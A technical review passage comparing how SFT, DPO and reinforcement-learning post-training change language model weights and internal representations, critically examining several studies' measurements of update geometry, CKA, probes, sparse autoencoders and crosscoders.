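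Something other than the top-token gap must also affect how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Between epochs 8 and 10, confident errors fell by 272 although the gap kept growing. With the capped loss, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, while the gap barely changed.

Ten epochs is also far more than usual; DPO recipes such as Olmo 3's use one. The model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO and 1,630 after the first epoch. The paper's counts for Mistral-7B's Instruct model range from 1,366 to 1,630 between comparisons, so a difference of 15 means little. In a Llama 3.1 SFT model, DPO raised the count from 102 to 132, a larger relative increase but only 0.6% of the questions. The results show that prolonged DPO can make a model overconfident, but they give less reason to expect a large effect from an ordinary run.

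Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their Instruct versions and found that the Instruct versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because it reflects every stage of post-training and a change of prompt format. When three Instruct models were given the same plain prompts as the base models, they made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the weights, but by their own counts the plain prompts removed 49% of the excess errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B.

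Qwen3-8B is the clearest case against margin growth as a general explanation. Its confident errors rose from 50 in the base model to 1,768 in the Instruct version, the largest increase of the five. Yet when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO themselves, its top-token gap didn't grow, so their experiment didn't reproduce the Instruct version's rise in confidence.

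## Comparing supervised and preference updates trained on the same problems

To compare the weight changes from SFT and DPO directly, Nikolich and colleagues trained both from one model on one pool of mathematics solutions. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions per problem for about 40,000 problems, and an automatic check marked each solution right or wrong. All six runs trained rank-32 attention adapters for the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, with the same random starting values and batches of 32. The main comparisons use the adapters at step 1,000. The six losses differ in how they use the solutions:

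| Loss | Use of the solutions |
|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates all of them, right or wrong |
| RFT (rejection-sampling fine-tuning) | Imitates only the right ones |
| RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning) | Imitates all of them, with a weight that depends on the mark |
| DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) | Like SFT, but multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each solution by its mark minus the average mark for that problem, plus 0.1 |
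| DPO | Prefers one solution to another for the same problem |

DPO used about 1,800 pairs, while the other losses used about 75,000 solutions. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the others', because it diverged at higher rates.

### Cosine and principal angles between updates

The cosine between two updates depends on both their input directions and their output directions. If each update has a single term, u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, where v is the input direction, u is the output direction and all four vectors have length 1, the cosine between the updates is (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂). This is the cosine between the output directions times the cosine between the input directions.

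For example, take one matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both write to the output direction (1, 0), but the first reads the input direction (1, 0) and the second reads (0, 1). The cosine between the matrices is the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions, which is 1 × 0 = 0.

Principal angles compare whole sets of directions. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For example, the plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) shares its first axis with the plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87), but their second axes are 60° apart, so the principal angles are 0° and 60°. If the columns of matrices U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit directions that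 span each subspace, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles, which are 1 and 0.5 in this example.

Nikolich and colleagues applied this to the ten strongest output directions of each update. The table compares each loss with SFT, and its last two columns give the agreement between the single strongest directions.

| Loss | Cosine with SFT | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Output agreement | Input agreement |
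|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.98 | 6.7° | 36° | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8.2° | 40° | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 18.5° | 76° | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DFT | 0.57 | 26.7° | 85° | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 54.6° | 90° | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |

SFT, RFT and RIFT made almost the same update, and DPO's was nearly perpendicular to it. DPO's update also had about a thirteenth of the norm and a higher effective rank (24.5, compared with about 16 for the others, out of a possible 32). The update directions followed the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B.

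Multiplying the last two columns roughly reproduces the cosines. For DPO, the product is 0.11 × 0.68 ≈ 0.07, so its update differs from SFT's mainly in what it writes. The two updates still have something in common, because the smallest angle between them is below the 80–85° or so expected for two unrelated sets of ten directions in matrices of this size. The largest angle of 90° is not very informative, since unrelated sets would have that too.

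SFT, RFT and RIFT may agree because they trained on nearly the same text and weighted it nearly the same way. The small number of DPO pairs suggests that the teacher rarely gave both right and wrong solutions to the same problem. If so, most of its solutions were probably right.

### What the learning rate and the seed can explain

Changing the learning rate alone can substantially change an update's direction. When Nikolich and colleagues raised the SFT rate tenfold, the two updates had a cosine of about 0.55 (an angle of 57°), and the norm grew only about threefold. SFT at DPO's rate might therefore be closer to DPO than the higher-rate SFT update was, which had a cosine with DPO of 0.06 (87°). The angle between DPO and the low-rate SFT update could be as small as 30°, a cosine of 0.87. That would be a coincidence, because unrelated rotations in so many dimensions seldom line up, but measuring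 the cosine between those two updates would show how close they are.

The seed can matter even more. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the updates from two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, while those from SFT and RFT with the same seed had a similarity of 0.996. Loss barely rose along the interpolation between the two SFT updates, so the runs had reached much the same solution with different weights.

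The cause is LoRA's random matrix A. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) explains that the gradient for B is the full matrix's gradient, G, projected through A. After one step of plain gradient descent from B = 0, the update BA is therefore proportional to GAᵀA. Its output directions come from G, which is the same for both seeds if they see the same data. Its input directions are linear combinations of A's 32 random rows, which barely overlap between seeds. In the experiment, agreement between seeds was 0.99 for the strongest output directions and 0.07 for the strongest input directions. Multiplying these two values gives the cosine of 0.07.

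These grounds don't justify dismissing the DPO result, however. SFT and DPO started from the same A, and their output directions agreed at only 0.11, even though those directions hardly changed between seeds. That figure is better evidence of a real difference than the overall cosine.

But updates can also be nearly perpendicular when neither comes from DPO. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared models that different groups had trained from the same base. Leaving out one doubtful pair, the cosines between updates ranged from 0.003 to 0.146, all higher than expected by chance. The one pair of SFT models had a cosine of 0.022, lower than the 0.06 between SFT and DPO. Nearly perpendicular updates can also lead to similar performance. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy with updates whose cosine was about 0.0001.

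The runs also differed in how often they repeated examples. By step 1,000, each had processed 32,000 examples, which was less than half a pass over the SFT data but about 18 passes over DPO's 1,800 pairs. DPO also used far fewer problems, and only those for which the teacher's solutions could form a pair. Running SFT on the preferred solutions, with DPO's learning rate and number of steps, would remove these differences.

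### The size and rank of the DPO update

Most of the thirteenfold gap in norm probably comes from the training settings. If a tenfold change in learning rate changes the norm about threefold, a roughly fourfold gap remains. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the gap at equal learning rates by fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on a preference dataset for 600 steps with float32 master weights.

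| Learning rate | Relative norm, SFT | Relative norm, DPO | SFT ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13% | 0.032% | 4.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60% | 0.29% | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7% | 3.0% | 1.2 |

At 7 billion weights, the ratio was 2.2 at the lowest learning rate and 1.1 at the middle one, with only one seed at each. DPO seems to move the weights less than SFT, but the difference shrinks as the learning rate rises, so the objective alone does not determine the ratio.

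Shiromani defines an update's leverage as the KL divergence it causes in the model's output, divided by the KL divergence caused by a random weight change of the same size. In released models, leverage was about 5 for SFT and between 378 and 22,570 for DPO. However, leverage generally falls as an update grows, and the released SFT updates were at least a hundred times larger than most of the DPO ones. In the controlled runs, at a relative norm of 0.1%, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of SFT. Most of the gap between the released models therefore can't be attributed to the choice between SFT and DPO alone.

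The higher effective rank of DPO updates doesn't generalise either. Qi and colleagues report stable rank, a related measure, for three public pipelines. In OLMo 2 7B, it was 156 for the SFT update and 20 for the DPO update, the reverse of what Nikolich and colleagues found. In the other two pipelines, the DPO update had the higher stable rank, at 27 against 20 in the Mistral models behind Zephyr and 24 against 11 in a pair of Qwen2.5-Math models. The stages also differed in data and settings, but the figures show that DPO updates aren't always spread over more directions than SFT updates.

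### Which model moved away from the base

Nikolich and colleagues emphasise that DPO reached the highest accuracy of the six losses on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The base model's score changes how this result should be interpreted. The table shows a second set of measurements from the same paper, which also includes the 30 AIME26 competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME26 |
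|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94.0% | 16.7% |
| SFT | 87.6% | 6.7% |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 6.7% |
| DPO | 94.2% | 13.3% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 20.0% |

On GSM8K, DPO solved about three more problems than the original model, which is well within the noise, so it kept an ability that SFT damaged. The wrong solutions in the SFT data weren't the main cause of the damage, since RFT left them out and still scored about the same as SFT. The DPO run may simply have changed the model very little. AIME26 is too small to rank these models. DPO's score on it, reported as 30.0% in the paper's abstract, fell to 13.3% in the second set of measurements, a difference of five problems.

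The interpolation test is also weak evidence that DPO found a separate solution. Nikolich and colleagues mixed two updates in varying proportions, merged each mixture into the base model and measured the resulting model's loss on GSM8K answers. They report a sharp barrier between RIFT and DPO, meaning a point between the two models where the loss is higher than at either end. But the losses they give (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64) rise all the way to the DPO model, so they don't show a barrier.

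This test measures the loss on the final answer when it directly follows the question, with no working. A model that has learned to reason first will assign that answer a low probability, even if it is good at mathematics. On the AIME26 problems they solved, the median answer was 5,100 characters long for the DPO model and 1,100 for the SFT model. A fairer test would measure accuracy along the same path, with each mixture writing out its own working.

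A similar problem affects the comparison of internal representations. From layer 25 onwards, DPO's CKA with both Offline GRPO and DFT fell to about 0.45, while CKA between SFT and RIFT stayed above 0.99. Nikolich and colleagues describe this as a collapse in DPO's late layers. But each score compares two trained models, so a low score doesn't show which of them moved away from the base. DPO's small update and unchanged accuracy suggest that the other models moved more. Measuring CKA between each model and the base would show whether they did.

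### Whether the data or the loss sets the direction

Nikolich and colleagues also ran online GRPO for 600 steps, sampling eight new answers per problem from the model being trained (on-policy sampling). The resulting update had a cosine similarity of 0.025 with the SFT update and about a tenth of the SFT update's norm. Offline GRPO weights answers in a similar way but uses the teacher's fixed solutions, and its update had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the SFT update. They conclude that on-policy sampling, more than the group-relative loss, moves the update away from SFT's.

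The source of the answers probably matters, but the learning rate is uncertain here too, because the paper gives it as 1 × 10⁻⁶ in one place, 10 × 10⁻⁶ in another, and the same as SFT's elsewhere. On-policy training doesn't lead to one common direction, since online GRPO was also nearly perpendicular to DAPO, another on-policy method, with a cosine of −0.16.

DPO's update was perpendicular even though it used the teacher's solutions, so on-policy data isn't necessary for a perpendicular update. The direction shared by SFT, RFT and RIFT may consist largely of imitating the teacher's writing style, which would fit all these results. Both solutions in a DPO pair come from the teacher, so much of what they have in common cancels in the gradient, and online GRPO doesn't train on the teacher's text.

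Offline GRPO falls in between because it adds 0.1 to each solution's weight. If three of four solutions are right, the average mark is 0.75 and the weights are 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 and −0.65, which sum to 0.4. If all four are right, each has a weight of 0.1. The total is positive in both cases, so on balance the loss still rewards imitation. This explanation is untested, but SFT on the model's own correct answers would be a good test. If imitation of the teacher is responsible, the resulting update should point away from the ordinary SFT update.

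Evidence from forgetting also points to the importance of on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, on-policy methods stayed closer to the base model's output than offline methods, whether or not they used wrong answers as negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* found that SFT on answers sampled once from the initial model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show that on-policy data determines the direction of the weight change.

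Qi and colleagues make the stronger claim that, once data and compute are matched, the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning has almost no effect on the direction of the update. Their evidence is the doubtful pair mentioned above, two 14-billion-weight UniReason models whose updates had a cosine of 0.98. They probably got this figure by subtracting the wrong base. They list the starting model as Qwen3-14B, but *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which introduced the UniReason models, lists it as Qwen3-14B-Base. Subtracting Qwen3-14B from both models would add the same large difference to both updates, which would raise their cosine.

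The sizes of the updates support this suspicion. The GRPO update was 8.25% of the size of the weights, compared with 0.1–0.5% for four of the other five reinforcement learning runs from a base model. The SFT update was 8.4%. If the GRPO update was almost entirely the common difference, and SFT added a small change perpendicular to it, the cosine would be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on several tasks in sequence. Updates measured from the original base looked alike because they shared earlier training, but the cosines between the separate reinforcement learning stages were at most 0.004 in absolute value.

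### How LoRA updates develop during SFT and reinforcement learning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, separated the loss from the data by changing one part of training at a time. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion weights on two mathematics datasets, with rank-16 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. Each model went through four kinds of training at the same four learning rates:

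1. SFT on the dataset's reference solutions.
2. RFT on correct solutions that a model had generated.
3. RFT with the average mark for each problem subtracted from every solution's mark.
4. GRPO, which adds online sampling and a few other changes.

The study tracked the effective rank of each update during training and how fast its main directions rotated after step 5. SFT behaved like RFT, and GRPO behaved like RFT with the average subtracted. Subtracting the average therefore separated the two groups, while switching to generated solutions or sampling online had little effect.

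The table shows the trend in effective rank across the eight models, with accuracy on GSM8K from separate runs of Llama-3.2-3B.

| Learning rate | Effective rank, SFT | Effective rank, GRPO | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Falls | Falls | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Rises after about step 25 | Falls | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Rises after about step 25 | Falls | 42.7% | 0.2% |
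| 5 × 10⁻³ | Falls | Falls | 0.6% | 0.0% |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, SFT and GRPO reached nearly equal accuracy, but their effective ranks moved in opposite directions, so neither the learning rate nor poor performance can explain this difference. At the lowest rate, both ranks fell, so a comparison at that rate alone would have missed the difference. GRPO's directions also rotated much faster than SFT's at low rates, but the gap narrowed as the rate increased.

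Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Fitting the data strengthens the directions that already respond most, which concentrates the update, while noise in the gradients spreads it out. The effect of noise grows with the square of the learning rate, so SFT's effective rank can rise once the learning rate is high enough. Subtracting the average cancels much of what the solutions to one problem have in common. In their model, this weakens the spreading more than the concentration, and also removes a steady pull that would otherwise keep successive steps in the same direction.

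This is compatible with the finding that online and offline GRPO end in different directions, because Liu and colleagues compared each update with earlier versions of itself, whereas Nikolich and colleagues compared the final updates of different runs. The source of the answers could determine an update's final direction, while the subtraction determines how the update changes during training.

Liu and colleagues didn't test DPO, whose gradient has a similar cancellation. To extend their method to DPO, one could start with SFT on the preferred answers, then add the rejected answers with a negative weight, and finally add the reference model and the factor that shrinks as the margin grows. If every run used the same pairs, seed and learning rate, the cosine between the updates from consecutive runs would show which part of the DPO loss makes the update's direction differ from that of SFT.

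## Comparing internal representations before and after training

Two weight updates can point in different directions and still have similar effects on what a model computes, so the activations are worth comparing directly. Researchers run the same text through the model before and after a training stage, record the activations at the same tokens and layers, and measure how much they differ. If each model were given its own answers instead, the activations could differ because the text differed, not because the models process text differently.

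### Mean activation shift and CKA

The mean activation shift is the measure that takes the least compute. It is the difference between the trained model's vector and the original model's vector at each token, averaged over many prompts. The result is a single vector whose length shows how far training moved the average representation.

Averaging the shift over all prompts can hide changes that cancel out. If training moves the representations of harmful requests by (0, 1) and those of harmless ones by (0, −1), the mean shift over equal numbers of each is zero, even though the model now represents the two differently. Computing the shift separately for each kind of prompt avoids this.

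CKA compares the arrangement of the representations instead of their position. Let X hold the original model's vectors, one row per token, and let Y hold the trained model's. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is the cosine between two tables, each of which lists how similar every token is to every other token in one of the models. CKA is therefore close to 1 if tokens that were similar before training are still similar afterwards.

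CKA has three blind spots:

- Subtracting the means removes any constant shift, so adding the same vector to every representation leaves CKA at 1. The mean shift would detect that change.
- Rotating all the representations together also leaves CKA at 1, although later layers with unchanged weights would misread the rotated vectors.
- Directions with a large spread dominate the score. Suppose four tokens have the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and training moves the last two to (0, 0). The model can no longer tell those two tokens apart, but CKA is still 0.99.

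### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of activations. It can detect the loss of a small but important distinction that CKA would miss, provided the investigator tests for it.

Applying a probe fitted to the original model to the trained model tests whether the old direction still carries the information. Fitting a new probe to the trained model tests whether any direction does. If the old probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while a new one reaches 90%, the information is still there but in a different direction.

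A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that the information is gone, because later layers can extract it nonlinearly, while the probe only computes a weighted sum.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to choose in advance which property to look for. The SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Training a separate SAE for each model makes comparison difficult, because two SAEs learn different dictionaries even when the model is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Researchers therefore usually train one SAE on the original model and apply it to both the original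 and the fine-tuned model.

An SAE trained on the base model may have no features for what later training added. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of Qwen3-1.7B. The base model's SAE reconstructed about 94% of the variance in the activations of the base, SFT and GRPO models. But the change in activations it reconstructed had a cosine similarity with the true change of only 0.32 for SFT and 0.26 for GRPO. An SAE can reconstruct two models well and still reconstruct the difference between them poorly, because that difference may be no larger than the SAE's error on either model.

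Some SAE statistics can reflect the base model or the SAE itself rather than the effects of training. The top 1% of active features in one layer received 42.9% of the total connection strength from an earlier layer in the GRPO model and 42.7% in the base model, so this concentration was mostly present before reinforcement learning. The number of active features couldn't change, because this SAE always keeps exactly 50.

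### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once, so it can include features that only the trained model has. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use this form:

f = ReLU(E₀a₀ + E₁a₁ + b)

â₀ = D₀f + c₀ and â₁ = D₁f + c₁

Here a₀ and a₁ are the original and trained models' activations for the same token, and f is a single list of feature activations, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The matrices D₀ and D₁ convert f into approximations of a₀ and a₁. Each feature has one column in each matrix, and the length of its D₁ column divided by the sum of the two lengths shows which model the feature belongs to. If the D₀ and D₁ lengths are 1 and 3, the ratio is 0.75, so the feature contributes more to the trained model. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both.

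This ratio can make a shared feature look specific to one model. The training loss penalises the lengths of both columns whenever a feature is active. If a feature contributes only a little to the original model, shrinking its D₀ column to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that ordinary crosscoders produce false chat-specific features, and proposed corrections.

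The ratio also does not measure direction. A feature with columns of equal length has a ratio of 0.5 even if the columns are perpendicular, so researchers need the angle between them as well. They also cannot match features between two separate crosscoders, one for SFT and one for reinforcement learning, so Shi and colleagues added a third encoder and decoder to give the base, SFT and reinforcement learning models one shared dictionary.

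### Reruns of SFT and DPO

All these tools will find some difference between any two checkpoints. Chen and colleagues asked how large that difference is compared with the difference between two runs of the same recipe. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions, using rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices for SFT and DPO and full fine-tuning for GRPO. They then compared the models through a graph of features that tend to be active together:

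1. Run 500 passages of general text through the model and record the last token's activations in layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert them to features with SAEs trained on the base model.
3. Multiply the activation of each layer-14 feature by that of each layer-22 feature, keep the largest products for each passage, and average over the passages.
4. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages as the edges of the graph.

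The distance between two models is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct edges that appear in both graphs. If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 edges, the distance is 1 − 9,700/10,300 = 0.058.

| Training | Distance from base | Distance between reruns | Runs outside the rerun range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
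| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The last column gives the number of runs that ended up farther from the base model than any two reruns were from each other. Every SFT run did, although two SFT reruns were more than half as far from each other as either was from the base. A study with only one SFT model would have attributed all of that model's distance from the base to SFT, including the part that varies from run to run.

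The SFT result also held in Llama-3.1-8B, where the distances from the base were 0.044–0.045 and the distances between reruns were 0.022–0.026. Full SFT on the same data moved Qwen's graph much further, by 0.31–0.32, with reruns 0.10–0.13 apart. CKA and an SAE with random directions both detected the SFT change about as well as the trained SAE did, so the finding doesn't depend on the SAE's features being meaningful.

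DPO's distances barely changed between 12 and 60 steps, probably because they are close to the smallest distance this method can resolve. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the graph of the unchanged base model on a different type of GPU, it was 0.037 from the first version, as far as any DPO run was from the base. They suspect the two GPUs round intermediate results differently, which reorders edges near the 10,000 cutoff. Any small change to the weights would also alter the rounding, so it might move the graph by a similar amount without meaningfully changing the model. Adding tiny random changes to the base weights and rebuilding the graph on the same GPU would test this.

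The GPU problem had already produced one false result. In the original graphs, 0, 2 and 4 of the four DPO runs fell outside the rerun range at 12, 29 and 60 steps, so the effect appeared to grow with training. Chen and colleagues then rebuilt everything on one GPU type, got counts of 3, 1 and 3, and withdrew the claim. The count also depends on the measure. At 29 steps, no DPO runs were outside the range by CKA, but three were by average SAE feature activity.

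Training can change a model's behaviour a lot without a detected change in its representations, as happened with GRPO. It raised function-calling accuracy from 53% to about 89%, while SFT's gain, from 53% to 64%, was within the noise. But the graph came from general text, so GRPO may have changed how the model processes function calls without affecting much else. Repeating the test on function-calling prompts couldn't settle this, because the method failed to detect even the SFT change on those prompts.

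### What a few reruns can certify

The size of the SFT gap alone gives little statistical certainty. The null hypothesis is that the base model is no different from another rerun. If so, each of the five models (the base and four reruns) is equally likely to be the odd one out, meaning that it is farther from all the others than they are from one another. The base therefore has at most a 1/5 probability of being the odd one out, however large the gap. The four reruns give six distances, but this doesn't lower the limit, because the distances all come from the same four models.

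With k reruns, the p-value can't be below 1/(k + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT reruns, and all 20 were outside the range, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or 0.048. They also report a gap of 17.8 standard deviations for SFT, which measures the size of the gap but doesn't give a probability.

Comparing SFT directly with DPO gives a lower p-value from fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were farther from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, each of the 70 ways of dividing eight runs into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of these put the four largest distances together, so p is at most 2/70, or 0.029. Chen and colleagues chose this calculation after seeing the results, but the gap between the groups was five times the spread within either group.

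This is good evidence that the two recipes change representations differently, but not that their objectives cause the difference. The SFT learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times DPO's. SFT also used 900 examples and some dropout (randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training), while DPO used 398 pairs and no dropout. In Shiromani's full fine-tuning runs at the same two rates, SFT at the higher rate changed the weights about 13 times as much as DPO at the lower one, but only 1.2 times as much when both used the higher rate. The learning rate could therefore explain much of the gap in representations too.

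Chen and colleagues also ran a causal test that they had planned in advance. They took the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph and corrupted them on 4,816 new prompts. This changed the SFT model's output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting random features that were active equally often, so the features do affect the output. But if SFT had built a new mechanism from them, corrupting them should have affected the SFT model more than the base model, relative to corrupting features whose edges appeared only in the base graph. At two of the three graph sizes tested, it affected the SFT model less by this measure, and at the smallest size the features from the base graph failed a validity check. The graph therefore shows that SFT changed which features are active together, but not that it changed how the model computes its answers.

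### Rewriting or reweighting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that SFT rewrites the internal structures behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly reweights them, changing how often or how strongly the model uses structures it already has. All their "reward" runs used DPO.

Wang and colleagues studied repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behaviour, they used a classifier to select a small set of MLP neurons that predicted it, then found the main directions in which those neurons' values varied. They called the subspace spanned by these directions the behaviour's chart. The overlap between two charts is the average squared cosine of their principal angles, so it is 1 for identical charts and 0 for perpendicular ones.

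Full fine-tuning was used to increase each behaviour in some runs ("up") and reduce it in others ("down"). The repetition scores below measure repeated three-character sequences, and the sycophancy scores measure preference for the sycophantic answer.

| Behaviour | Training | Overlap with base, up / down | Behaviour score, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.37 |
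| Repetition | DPO | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.56 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.30 |

The average overlap with the base was 0.939 for DPO and 0.745 for SFT. The overlap may be higher for DPO simply because DPO from the base model hardly changed the behaviour, as the last column shows. Its two sycophancy runs, trained in opposite directions, ended only 0.04 apart, compared with 0.32 for SFT. For repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat itself did so slightly less than the one trained not to. These results therefore aren't evidence that DPO can change behaviour without moving the chart.

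Such a small effect is unsurprising given the training settings. DPO ran for 60 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and SFT ran for 100 to 600 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the peak rate multiplied by the number of steps was 33 to 200 times larger for SFT. A fairer comparison would stop SFT when it had changed the behaviour only as much as DPO did, and measure the overlap then.

The overlap may also depend more on which neurons the classifier selected than on any rotation of the model's representations. For repetition, the reported distances imply charts of about 25 dimensions. If 24 of 25 directions are identical and one is perpendicular, the overlap is 24/25 = 0.96 and the mean angle is 90°/25 = 3.6°, which match the values for the DPO "up" run. The "down" run's overlap of 0.92 and mean angle of 7.2° match two perpendicular directions. The classifier may simply have selected one or two different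 neurons. Classifiers of this kind often choose almost arbitrarily between neurons with correlated activations, so refitting one on slightly different data could also change the selection. Wang and colleagues used a single seed, so it's unclear how much of SFT's lower overlap comes from this instability.

The part of the claim about reweighting has even less support. To test it, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each behaviour's examples stood out within its chart, and how much the behaviour changed when they amplified the selected neurons or the chart directions. They report that DPO usually changed these measures only modestly too. The results therefore show that these DPO runs preserved the chart, but not that DPO worked by changing how the model used it.

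The contrast is less clear in the runs that applied DPO after SFT. The mean angle from the base chart was 22–28° after SFT alone and 29–36° after SFT and DPO. DPO added 4–9°, similar to the 4–10° it produced when applied to the base. Wang and colleagues stress that DPO doesn't undo SFT's changes. But judging by these angles, a short DPO run also seems to move the chart by a similar small amount wherever it starts.

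### Six preference methods in three model families

If DPO generally preserved a model's existing geometry, the effect should appear in other models and with other measures. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared DPO with five other preference methods. They started from three instruction-trained models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B) and trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices, using versions of one preference dataset.

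They fitted linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the final token's activations.

| Method | Effect on the probe's ability to separate the answers |
|---|---|
| KTO | Largest improvement |
| GRPO | Improvement, smaller than KTO's |
| PPO, SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Little change |
| DPO, ORPO (SFT with an added penalty on rejected answers) | Worse in Llama and Qwen |

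DPO trains a model to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, yet it made them harder for the probe to separate. This can happen because the DPO loss uses the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and doesn't require the final token's activations to differ along one direction. The probe result therefore doesn't mean that DPO failed to teach the preferences. On a general chat test, the DPO models scored within 0.15 points of their starting models on a ten-point scale.

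The crosscoder results conflict more directly with the idea that DPO leaves existing structures in place. Sinha and colleagues measured the angle between each shared feature's two columns and found that DPO rotated these features, while ORPO weakened them. By this measure, DPO rewrites features to some extent. Wang and colleagues could have missed this because they looked only at neurons that predict two behaviours, and they started DPO from a base model instead of an instruction-trained one.

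The effects also depended on the model family. ORPO strongly reduced the activation of a prominent SAE feature in Llama and Qwen, and their chat scores also fell, from 6.33 to 2.12 for Llama and from 7.35 to 5.41 for Qwen. SmolLM's score hardly changed (4.84 to 4.70). The weaker feature may therefore reflect general damage to the model rather than an effect specific to ORPO. Training those two families with ORPO at a lower learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

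The SAE figures warrant caution. The study reports that ORPO lowered the median activation in Qwen by 400%, which is impossible because these activations can't be negative. It also gives the dictionary size as 4,096 but refers to feature 15132 in Llama and feature 6910 in Qwen. As Chen and colleagues point out, the study doesn't compare the differences between methods with the variation between reruns. It also has no SFT runs, so it can test whether DPO preserves features but not whether DPO preserves more than SFT does.

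### Feature and circuit studies of SFT and reinforcement learning

Several studies comparing SFT with reinforcement learning support the first half of the slogan, that SFT rewrites. Shi and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on one mathematics dataset with each method. Most crosscoder features had a ratio near 0.5, so both methods kept most of the original features. SFT quickly added many specialised features and then stabilised, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout training.

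The two models were trained on the same dataset but learned from different text. The SFT model learned to imitate a teacher's worked solutions, while the reinforcement learning model was scored on its own answers, so some of the SFT-specific features could represent the teacher's style. SFT also damaged other abilities, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's score on a common-sense test from 77.6% to 30.1%, while the reinforcement learning model scored 76.1%. Testing a milder SFT run with similar mathematics scores but less forgetting would show whether the extra features are typical of SFT or only of overly aggressive SFT.

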